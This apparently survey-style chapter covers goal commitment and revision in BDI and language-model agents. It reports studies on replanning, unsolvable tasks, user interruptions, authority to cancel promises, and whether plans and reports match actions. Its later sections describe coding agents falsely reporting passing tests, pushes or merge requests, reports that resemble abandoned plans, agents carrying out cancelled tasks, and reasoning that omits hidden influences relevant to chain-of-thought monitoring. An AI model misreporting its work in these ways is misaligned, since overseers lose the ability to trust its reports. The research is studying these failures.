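Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent trying to book a hotel room must therefore eventually believe that it has booked one, even if no hotel ever had a room. So blind commitment makes sense only for goals that the agent is sure to reach.

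Designers can also mix the strategies, for example by making an agent open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. Such an agent would drop the booking if the user cancelled the trip, but once it had chosen a hotel by the station, it wouldn't compare hotels again as long as it could still get a room there.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

These definitions don't specify how often an agent should check whether its goal still makes sense. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulator for studying this question. In it, a robot moves around a grid where holes appear and disappear, and researchers can adjust both the robot and its world. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

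Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simpler version, in which the agent earns points by reaching holes before they disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, because a bold agent might keep walking to a hole that had already disappeared, or pass up a better one that had just appeared.

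A hotel-booking agent could therefore reconsider its plans rarely when there are plenty of rooms and more often during a festival, when the last room might be booked while it is still comparing hotels. Like Rosie, the repair robot, it can't know in advance when reconsidering will be worthwhile.

### When should a language model make a new plan?

Language-model agents face a similar choice about how often to write a new plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of replanning as:

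$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\big]$$

Here $c_t$ is the agent's context, $p_t$ is a new plan and $p_{t-1}$ is the existing one. $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from following a given plan, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the new plans the agent might write. The agent should replan only if this benefit outweighs the extra text, the time and the risk of instability, since an agent that keeps changing its plan may switch back and forth between subgoals. The benefit tends to grow as a plan gets older and after a surprise.

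Paglieri and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a task where the agent finds its way through a network it can only partly see. They told the agent to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals or never. An intermediate frequency worked best in both. In the network task, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often. Both environments paused while the agent planned, so lost time can't explain why constant replanning did worse. In Tileworld, by contrast, the world keeps changing while the agent deliberates.

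When told to plan only when necessary, the model often planned all the time or not at all. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 example games with plans at varying intervals. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded progress in the game and penalised long plans. The trained model scored 0.387, slightly above the untrained 70B model's 0.379, while writing 85% less text. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without the example games, an agent that could plan did worse than one that never planned.

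Reinforcement learning also made the agent better at dropping plans. A language model judged that the agent replanned appropriately in 41% of cases, up from 35% before training. However, the aim of the game stayed the same, so the agent was changing only how it pursued its goal.

A designer could have the scaffold control when the agent reconsiders a goal, instead of training the model to do so. Nowaczyk suggests triggers such as new evidence, a failed precondition or a risk above a set limit. The agent could then pursue its goal without reconsidering it most of the time, as long as the designer had chosen the right triggers.

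### Goals that cannot be achieved

Cohen and Levesque's agent must drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, so it has to recognise impossible goals. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise such goals. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, each with a hidden version in the planning language PDDL. The hidden version specifies exactly which actions are possible and whether any plan can reach the goal, so they didn't need another language model to judge the results.

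Ten of the tasks had no solution. In a delivery task, for example, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city. In a block-stacking task, they asked for a tower in which the blocks rested on one another in a circle.

Four models attempted every task in two ways:

- **Offline:** The model read the whole task and either wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. The researchers compared six prompting methods, for a total of 1,200 attempts.
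- **Online:** The model worked as an agent with tools for inspecting the simulated world and changing it. An impossible action, such as picking up a block with another on top, ended the attempt. The researchers compared three agent designs, for a total of 600 attempts.

Every model did worse online than offline, even though the online version should have been at least as easy. An agent could get the full task description with four tool calls, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out.

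| Result | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |
| Average success, from worst to best model | 17% to 61% | 5% to 37% |
| Average success, from worst to best prompting method or agent design | 28% to 48% | 19% to 23% |

GPT-4o had the best result in both versions. Online, the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Most failed attempts ended with an impossible action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents because they carried on without checking whether their beliefs were still correct.

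Overall, the models recognised 32 of 360 unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Thirteen of the 22 offline successes came from a single task, in which a robot had no gripper that could ever pick up a ball.

The online figure doesn't directly measure stubbornness, because in about nine out of ten misses the agent tried an impossible action, which ended the attempt before it could learn from the failure. A hotel agent whose search fails can usually try again, and might give up after repeated failures. But offline models recognised unsolvable tasks just as rarely, so the online rules can't fully explain the misses.

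The results varied more between models than between ways of using them. One online design added a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed each proposed action. This design did not raise success for any model, and it recognised no unsolvable tasks. The critic read the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the world. It also used up the agent's limited steps, so 15% of this design's attempts at solvable tasks ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% for the basic ReAct agent.

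With only 40 solvable tasks, a difference between two prompting methods had to be at least 25 percentage points to count as reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Smaller improvements may be real, but the experiment could not reliably detect them. None of the online designs kept a goal hierarchy, so the experiment did not test whether one would help an agent recognise a goal it cannot achieve.

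The four models, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old and do not reason at length before answering. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that required tools or abilities they lacked. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrongly carried on in 23.5% of cases. The two tests are too different to show how much models have improved, but a much stronger model still had trouble recognising impossible tasks.

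An agent can discover some of these problems before it starts. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks that are impossible with the available tools. An agent that can't reserve or pay for a hotel should tell the user at once instead of offering a list of hotels as if it had done the job. But it may have to search to find out that the hotels are all full. *AgentAbstain* also warns against refusing too readily. A user who says "ignore the usual policy and send anyway" has an unusual preference, but the request isn't impossible.

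### When the user changes the request

A user may also change the goal while the agent is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests this with 165 tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a map and a forum. Each agent started with an incomplete or incorrect request, then received another message 60% of the way through its original run. The message could add a requirement, correct a mistake or remove a detail. A task counted as a success only if the agent met the final request.

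When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 38%. The three open models succeeded at 30% or less. Most successful agents finished within about ten actions of the interruption, so allowing more steps helped little.

The message clearly helped Opus 4.5, which met the full request in 22 of the 165 tasks without it. With the message, the agent succeeded at 70 more and failed at one it would otherwise have completed. But the main comparison is with agents that never received the new information. Researchers would need to compare the interrupted agents with others that had the complete request from the start to measure how much the interruption itself hurt performance.

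The same problem affects the results with several interruptions. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no further messages to 42% with three. Each message supplied something the agent needed, so the increase doesn't mean that users should keep interrupting their agents.

An agent can acknowledge a change to its goal without acting on it. In one task, an agent had to compare walking and driving times to a university, and the user changed the starting point partway through. In one run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent updated the form and calculated the route again. An agent searching for hotels could make the same mistake if it updated its goal to "near the airport" but left the website's filter set to the conference district.

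### Keep, patch or discard?

When a request changes, an agent also has to decide what to do with its finished work. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives three options for each earlier result: keep it, patch it with an adjustment that takes little work, or discard it.

Chowdhury illustrates this with a hotel search, adapted here to the conference booking. Suppose the agent has searched for rooms on the right dates, then narrowed the list to those near the venue, and then to those under 180 euros. It has not yet compared the remaining hotels.

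| New message | Rooms on the right dates | Rooms near the venue | Rooms under 180 euros | Comparison still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Also check the reviews" | Keep | Keep | Keep | Include reviews |
| "The price doesn't matter" | Keep | Keep | Discard | Patch to use the longer list |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | Keep | Discard | Discard | Start from a new list |

The last row is the hardest because the agent may not notice that its list of cheap rooms is no longer usable. The price limit has not changed, but the agent made the list from rooms near the venue, so it contains none of the airport hotels the user now wants.

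Chowdhury treats these decisions as belief revision, the problem of how to change a set of beliefs after learning something new. The usual rules for belief revision come from a 1985 theory by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Adapted to an agent's plan, they become five requirements:

- **Success:** The revised plan meets the new request.
- **Inclusion:** The agent reuses only results that are still valid.
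- **Vacuity:** The agent leaves parts of the plan alone if the change does not affect them or anything they depend on.
- **Consistency:** No two results in the plan contradict each other.
- **Minimality:** The revised plan is the cheapest one that meets the new request.

### Why judging one step at a time fails

Chowdhury proves that asking a model whether each finished step's result is still usable can't always be both safe and efficient if the model sees only that step, and the hotel search shows why.

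Suppose an agent has completed the step "select rooms under 180 euros", and the user now wants to be near the airport. If the agent selected the rooms from a list of hotels near the venue, the result is out of date. If it selected them from a list of hotels across the whole city, the result is still good, and the agent can look for airport hotels within it.

The judge receives the same input in both versions, a step about price and a change that doesn't concern price. The proof assumes that the same input always produces the same answer, so the judge must give the same answer in both. If that answer is "keep", the agent uses an out-of-date list in the first version. If it is "discard" or "patch", the agent does unnecessary work in the second. This is true however capable the judge is, so a better model can't solve the problem without more information.

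The agent is missing information about whether its earlier steps are still valid. Chowdhury shows that this information is enough in principle, if the agent also has an exact method for finding the most efficient way to finish. But the model must still reason correctly about every step. Chowdhury's preferred design asks the model only once what has changed. Ordinary code then follows the dependencies between steps, keeping a step only if the change does not affect it and every step it relies on has also been kept.

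### How much work can the agent save?

Chowdhury compares methods by the share of possible savings they achieve:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{c_{\text{restart}} - c_{\text{method}}}{c_{\text{restart}} - c_{\text{oracle}}}$$

Each $c$ is a cost, and the oracle is a method with perfect knowledge of which results are still valid. Starting over therefore scores 0%, and making every decision perfectly scores 100%.

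The table gives results for 188 artificial plans. The numbers in brackets show how often the model reused a result that it should have thrown away or adjusted.

| Model | Sees each step alone | Also sees the status of earlier steps | Identifies the change once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% (30) | 52% (2) | 100% (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0) | 60% (17) | 100% (0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% (1) | 15% (0) | 100% (0) |

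In this test, dividing the work between the model and the code mattered more than the choice of model. Chowdhury built the plans to contain the kinds of dependency that cause trouble, so the test doesn't show how often such problems arise in practice.

CostBench, a set of simulated travel-planning tasks, is a less artificial test. Across 1,080 changed requests, choosing perfectly which old work to keep cost 43% less than restarting. Keeping everything gave the right answer only 67% of the time, and ignoring the change never did. When users described their changes indirectly, GPT-4o achieved 90% of the possible savings when it identified the change once and 44% when it judged each step. All its mistakes came from reading the phrase "that's more than I need" as a change of preference, which led to extra work but not to wrong answers.

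Judging steps separately can work well. In STT-Arena, where the agent works through a checklist of subgoals, GPT-4o achieved 98.5% of the possible savings this way and reused one outdated result. This may be because fewer of the subgoals in a checklist depend on one another.

Chowdhury also ran GPT-5 on 120 STT-Arena tasks with real tool calls. The agent succeeded 11% of the time when it started over, and no more often when it kept the finished work and the full conversation. When it kept the finished work but replaced the conversation with a short record of what was done and what remained, it succeeded 52% of the time. On the 12 tasks it completed both with the short record and by starting over, it used 41% fewer tool calls with the record.

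This experiment is some of the best evidence that an explicit record of progress can help an agent change course. It also suggests that an old conversation can make changing course harder, perhaps by drawing the model back to the earlier request. But the experiment removed the old conversation and added the record at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The method depends on the scaffold recording which requirements each step used. If some dependencies are missing, the agent can assume the affected step depends on everything, which is safe but wastes work. Discarding a result doesn't undo actions such as making a reservation. Chowdhury generated the changed requests from templates and paraphrases, and real users may describe what they want less clearly.

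### Discovering requirements one at a time

Sometimes an agent's goal stays the same, but it keeps learning why its plans won't work. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks. For example, an agent asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might plan to use an iron, then learn that the house doesn't have one or that the user worries about very hot tools. The agent learns about each restriction only when it proposes a plan that breaks it. In the main test, each task has about 20 hidden facts about the house and 22 user preferences, although an agent would normally run into only some of them.

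GPT-5 scored highest, at 67.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a plan that broke no restrictions in 91% of tasks, but only 34.5% of its final plans also met the standard for being practical, safe and likely to work. An agent can therefore respect every restriction and still have a plan that is unlikely to achieve its goal. Language models judged these plans, and human checks broadly agreed with their judgments.

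Liu and colleagues gave each of four models a list of the restrictions it had discovered so far. The share of plans that respected the restrictions typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but overall accuracy rose by less than three points for three of the models. The list helped them avoid old mistakes without making them much better at finding a new solution.

When the researchers told models what was wrong with an otherwise acceptable plan, accuracy improved by about ten points, but many revisions broke restrictions that the earlier plan had respected. The models may have focused on the latest criticism and overlooked older requirements. An agent booking a hotel might likewise find a room with better reviews that exceeds the price limit.

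Preferences caused more trouble than facts about the house. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because one preference can rule out many options. "There is no iron" excludes one tool, but "nothing that gets very hot" also excludes a steamer and a hairdryer.

### Who can cancel a goal?

With a single user, it is usually clear who can cancel a goal. In Codex, for example, the user or the system can clear a goal, but the model can't. The question is harder when a team shares an agent. Suppose Alice asks it to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. If Bob later says "don't book it", should the agent obey?

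Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, argue that this depends on Bob's relation to the promise and not on his rank. The agent made the promise to Alice, so only Alice, or someone that she or the organisation's policy authorises, can release the agent from it. They call this authority standing, and define who has it over a commitment $c$ as:

$$
\text{St}(c) = \{y\} \cup D(c) \cup P(c)
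$$

Here $y$ is the person the agent made the promise to, $D(c)$ is everyone that person has asked to decide about it, and $P(c)$ is everyone the organisation's policy allows to cancel it. A junior colleague has standing if Alice has asked them to decide, but her manager doesn't have it automatically.

People without standing can still provide useful information. If Bob says Alice no longer needs the room, the agent should ask Alice, and if he says the room is closed, it should check. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the background reason for the goal could be that Alice wants the room. Bob can give the agent evidence about whether she still wants it, but telling the agent to stop doesn't change what she wants.

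Wei and colleagues tested six models in simulated workplace chats. In each chat, the agent promised to do something when a condition was met, and the condition later came true. Before it did, someone sometimes tried to cancel the promise. The researchers varied who spoke, what they said, how long the agent had to wait, and whether its instructions included a policy on cancellations.

Smaller models often carried out promises that the right person had cancelled. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of cases where the requester had directly cancelled the promise, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then acting anyway a few messages later. Larger models made the opposite mistake of dropping promises when told to by a colleague with no authority to cancel them. Qwen3.8-27B did this in 89% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. In some of these cases, the models probably just failed to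 act rather than obeying the colleague, since they also dropped 31% and 17% of promises, respectively, that nobody had tried to cancel.

After the original requester had cancelled a task the agent had promised to do, a colleague with no authority to reinstate it told the agent to go ahead anyway. When given no policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of cases, while the sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, obeyed in 8%.

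A short policy that only the requester or someone they named could cancel, and that the agent should check other cancellations with the requester, fixed much of the larger models' mistake. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The smaller models still carried out cancelled promises, mainly because they lost track of the cancellation.

A written record that includes only the promise and whom the agent owes it to can make the agent more likely to carry out the promise after it has been cancelled. With such a record, which still listed the promise as open, Gemma-4-12B carried out cancelled promises in 74% of cases, up from 53%. Adding a line about the cancellation reduced the figure to 32%.

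Finally, the researchers had five of the models keep their own ledger of promises, recording each promise's status and who had changed it. In the table, "wrongly dropped" is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the agent dropped a promise when someone without standing tried to cancel it, compared with when nobody did. The first two results are from tests without a policy.

| Model | Carried out after cancellation: no ledger → ledger | Wrongly dropped: no ledger → ledger | Overall accuracy: policy → policy and ledger |
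|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 9 → 67 | 44% → 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 4% | 11 → 55 | 59% → 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% → 24% | −3 → 16 | 35% → 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 22 → 31 | 49% → 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 33 → 48 | 63% → 73% |

The ledger helped the agents remember cancellations, but without a policy they also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them. They then followed the ledger and dropped promises they should have kept. Every model was most accurate with both the ledger and the policy, although the improvement over the policy alone was statistically clear only for GPT-6 Luna.

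## Do the written goals show what the agent is doing and why?

Suppose a user who asked for a hotel notices the agent searching their email for the conference organisers' invitation. In a goal hierarchy, the answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" is the goal one level up, which is to find the venue's address. The goals below show how the agent is pursuing that goal, in this case by looking for the invitation. To learn why the agent is doing this now, the user needs to know the belief that triggered the step, that the conference website didn't load.

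In an AgentSpeak program, the parent plan shows why the agent is pursuing a goal, the steps show how, and the trigger and context condition show why now. A language-model agent records this information only if its designer asks for it. Zeng and colleagues' prompt requires a reason for each new goal, but Codex stores only the overall objective.

### Which explanations do people want?

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people from academic institutions about an imaginary kitchen robot. In one scenario, a user tells the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but the robot first goes to the dishwasher without them. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

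Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. For someone with a 50% chance of wanting one, that would raise the chance to about 77%. Participants also rated six explanations of each action.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts and an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
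| A long list of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Stating the overall goal was almost useless, presumably because the user had given the order and already knew the goal. People wanted to hear that the dishwasher was closed and the robot was going to open it. Similarly, "I'm booking your hotel" wouldn't explain why an agent is reading someone's email.

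Wang and colleagues turned these results into two algorithms for Jason, the AgentSpeak platform. The first keeps a list of the actions a user expects after each action. When the agent takes an action that isn't on the list, the algorithm explains it and adds it to the list. The second gathers the context conditions of the plans above the current one and finds the next action that will change one of them. In the dishwasher example, the condition is that the door is closed, and opening the door changes it. The robot's explanation therefore covers the closed door and the steps up to opening it.

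The participants only read about the robot, and the researchers did not test the generated explanations on users. A high rating also doesn't show that an explanation helps people catch mistakes. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured people's trust separately from how accurately they judged plans. Explanations from a language model helped people judge whether its plans were correct but had little effect on their trust, which depended mainly on the plans' actual correctness. Letting the model refine its plans showed some potential to raise trust but did not significantly improve people's judgement.

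People overseeing agents often don't read everything the agents produce. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) reviews several studies of this. In interviews, 17 developers described making spot checks rather than full reviews. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found plain lists of actions cumbersome to check, and an interface for finding errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

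### How an explanation can be false

An explanation can be clear and useful to the reader but still be wrong about the agent. This can happen in three ways:

- The agent departs from its plan. Its stack contains "find the venue's address", but it is looking at restaurants.
- Its report leaves out or alters what it did. It tells the user that it checked the cancellation terms, but it never opened that page.
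- The stated goal played no part in the choice. The agent says it picked a hotel for its location, but it would have picked the first hotel on the page anyway.

Someone with the action log can often tell when an agent has departed from its plan or made a false report. Researchers usually need an experiment to find out whether a goal affected a choice, because the actions may look the same whether or not it did.

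### Do agents follow their plans?

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 attempts by programming agents to fix problems in real software. The standard plan in their scaffold, SWE-agent, has four phases: explore the code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers ran four models with this plan, with no plan and with six variations. They scored compliance as:

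$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

$PPC$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and $POC$ is the share that it started in the right relative order. $PPF$ starts at 1 and falls if the agent adds other kinds of work. An agent that completes all four phases and adds nothing, but writes its test before exploring the code, scores 1 on $PPC$, 0.75 on $POC$ and 1 on $PPF$, for an overall score of 0.91.

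Compliance varied between models. Devstral-small, a small coding model, followed the planned order but added work, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, especially on easier problems. Some of this compliance was habit, since most of Devstral-small's attempts followed the standard order even without a plan. When the plan put the patch before the test, the model often wrote the test first anyway. An observer who saw this agent follow the standard plan therefore couldn't tell whether it was using the plan or repeating what it had learned in training.

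A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. All four models fixed fewer problems without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan least, but its success rate still fell substantially without it. Reminding the agents of the plan every five steps improved their success, although it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3.

Departing from the plan sometimes worked better. Each model fixed some problems only when it had no plan. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the model with the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. However, the models may have seen some of these problems in training, so skipping the test might not work on new ones.

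Those plans came from the researchers or the scaffold. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three models on plans they wrote themselves. An agent counted as keeping to its plan only if it carried out every checkable step in the stated order, though it could do other things in between. On household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, agents generally kept to between 22% and 45% of their plans, but Gemma-4-26B kept to only 12% on software repairs. On WebArena, another set of web tasks, agents kept to between 42% and 68%.

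Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Part of this drop comes from the strict measure, which counts a plan as not followed if the agent misses one step. An agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each step would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a seven-step plan 21%. Agents typically kept to fewer than a quarter of their hierarchical plans, which also tended to be long.

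It is hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The automatic checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A scaffold can make agents follow the plan. Oota and colleagues built one that works through a hierarchical plan and assigns each subgoal to a worker agent. This makes the plan a reliable guide to the order of the work, much like an AgentSpeak stack. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84%. But agents often ran out of steps, and they completed every part of a hierarchical plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

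### Comparing plans, actions and reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Most used Claude Code. The researchers compared the agent's plan, action log and final report. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, so the log can be used to check both.

To compare the three, they sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading files, changing files and running commands. They then measured how far the agent departed from its plan:

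$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$P$ is the sequence of planned steps, $|P|$ is its length and $L$ is the sequence of logged actions. $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both $P$ and $L$, even with other steps in between. If an agent plans to read a file, change it and run a test, but only reads the file and runs the test, the divergence is one third.

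Plans and logs diverged by an average of 0.357 across the 2,646 sessions that had both. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that changes the wrong file still counts as following a plan to change a file. High divergence was not a sign of bad work, since developers were just as likely to revise the agent's code later whether or not it had followed its plan.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This figure overstates how much the reports left out, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated the tests" would count as one action even if the agent had changed thirty files. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, which could cover at most 7% of the actions.

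The researchers also asked a language model to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented actions, was 0.202 out of 1. Brevity explains much of this too, since a report that correctly listed four of 59 actions and invented none would score only 0.13. The low scores show that a developer can't reconstruct a session from the agent's report, but the reports weren't necessarily misleading.

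False claims are more worrying. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had searched the test files without running them. Another agent reported creating a request to merge its changes, when it had only looked at existing files and test results. A third claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no push command.

The study couldn't establish how common false claims are, because its measure of them failed validation. A language model decided whether the log supported claims that simple rules couldn't match. When a person checked 99 of these decisions, the two agreed on only 56%, with a kappa of 0.185. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the overall estimate that 35% of claims were unsupported. They did not select the 99 claims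 to represent all reports, so the person's decisions can't be used to estimate the overall rate either.

### Reports that resemble the abandoned plan

When an agent departs from its plan, its report could follow either what it did or what it had intended to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compare the two with a repair index:

$$\text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

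$R$ is the sequence of steps in the report. The index is positive if the report matches the plan better than the log, and negative if it matches the log better.

The median index was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, and to match the plan better when agents departed furthest from it. A developer who relies on the report may therefore get the least accurate account when the agent has departed furthest from its plan.

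Divergence and the repair index are both calculated from the action log, which could create part of this correlation. For example, a log that consists almost entirely of reading files would match both the plan and the report poorly, raising both measures. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but that doesn't rule out this effect. The researchers also point out that the correlation doesn't show intent to mislead. A model might use its plan as an outline when it writes a summary.

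The plan can be hard to identify. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and plans in ordinary prose. The two agreed poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.275. Agents typically wrote the task list early, based on the user's request, and wrote the prose plans after reading some code, to cover the next few steps. Both could be accurate, just as "book a hotel" and "open the invitation" can describe the same work. A goal hierarchy would connect them, but in these sessions a reader had to work out which steps belonged to which task.

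### Changing the stated goal

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows why it can be misleading to test whether a goal matters by deleting it and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Suppose an agent's plan tells it to check hotel ratings before prices. If the agent would check ratings first anyway, deleting the plan changes nothing, even if the agent would have obeyed a plan that told it to check prices first.

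In each customer-service task, the agent could read two useful records, A and B, in either order. The researchers compared a plan to read A first, a plan to read B first, and no plan. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 96 retail tasks.

| Plan | Agent chooses A |
|---|---|
| Read A first | 90.9% |
| None | 84.9% |
| Read B first | 0.3% |

Deleting the plan to read A first reduced the share by only 6 percentage points, while replacing it with the opposite plan reduced it by nearly 91. The two effects are related by:

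$$
p(A \mid P_A) - p(A \mid P_B) = \big[p(A \mid P_A) - p(A \mid \varnothing)\big] + \big[p(A \mid \varnothing) - p(A \mid P_B)\big]
$$

Here $p(A \mid P_A)$ is the probability that the agent chooses A when its plan is to read A first, $P_B$ is the opposite plan, and $\varnothing$ means no plan. The first bracket is the effect of deleting the plan. This effect is small whenever the agent tends to choose A without a plan, even if it would readily follow a plan to choose B.

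That default could depend on the order of a list. In a separate test on 20 retail tasks, Luna chose A 96.7% of the time without a plan, but it never chose A when the researchers reversed the list of records. With a plan, it followed the stated priority in both orders. An agent without a stated priority might therefore open a particular hotel's page because that hotel is listed first, and its goal record would probably not show this.

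Swapping the plan shows that an agent can respond to a stated goal, but not that it needed the goal to make its original choice. The agent that read A under the first plan would probably have read A without it. The researchers also supplied the plans as instructions, and an agent might pay less attention to goals that it wrote itself. Although the plans strongly influenced the next step, they did not make agents more successful. When Li and colleagues let agents finish whole tasks, success with a plan ranged from 19 points lower than without one to 8 points higher, and most of the differences were too uncertain to interpret.

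An agent may also act on a stated conclusion but ignore the stated reason for it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) changed a fact in an agent's finished reasoning, such as whether a file was locked. The change made some commands more or less likely, but in only one case did it alter whether the agent moved the file. In one example, the edited text listed a file as unlocked but still contained the original decision not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. If a goal stack works the same way, changing the reason for a goal might have no effect unless the goal itself also changes. The edit came after the agent had written its plan, so the fact could still have affected the plan.

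### When does the model decide?

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a decision develops as a model reasons. They placed gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a simple grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction immediately.

The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could also locate the sentence stating the choice. In almost all of them, the preference had settled before that sentence, typically by more than 500 tokens, so the sentence usually did not produce the decision.

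The earlier text still affected the model's choice. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different position in the grid, it usually chose the move that reasoning had originally led to. They also inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. So written reasoning can influence a choice even if the model makes the decision before stating it.

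The model sometimes chose a move that conflicted with what it could correctly report. In three examples, it reported, in answer to a separate question, that a wall blocked its path, but still chose to walk into the wall. An observer with only the correct report would have predicted a different move.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers often test the faithfulness of written reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user prefers a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of that answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 open models and found that the rate of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates depend on what the researchers count as an acknowledgement.

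A model may also acknowledge an influence in its reasoning but not in the answer it gives the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), this happened in 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint had an effect, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. Like the answer, a goal record is separate from the model's reasoning and might have similar gaps, but these experiments tested single answers, not goal records.

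Developers of the leading models provide limited evidence on this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that none reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, so their models are hard to compare.

### Reading plans from inside the network

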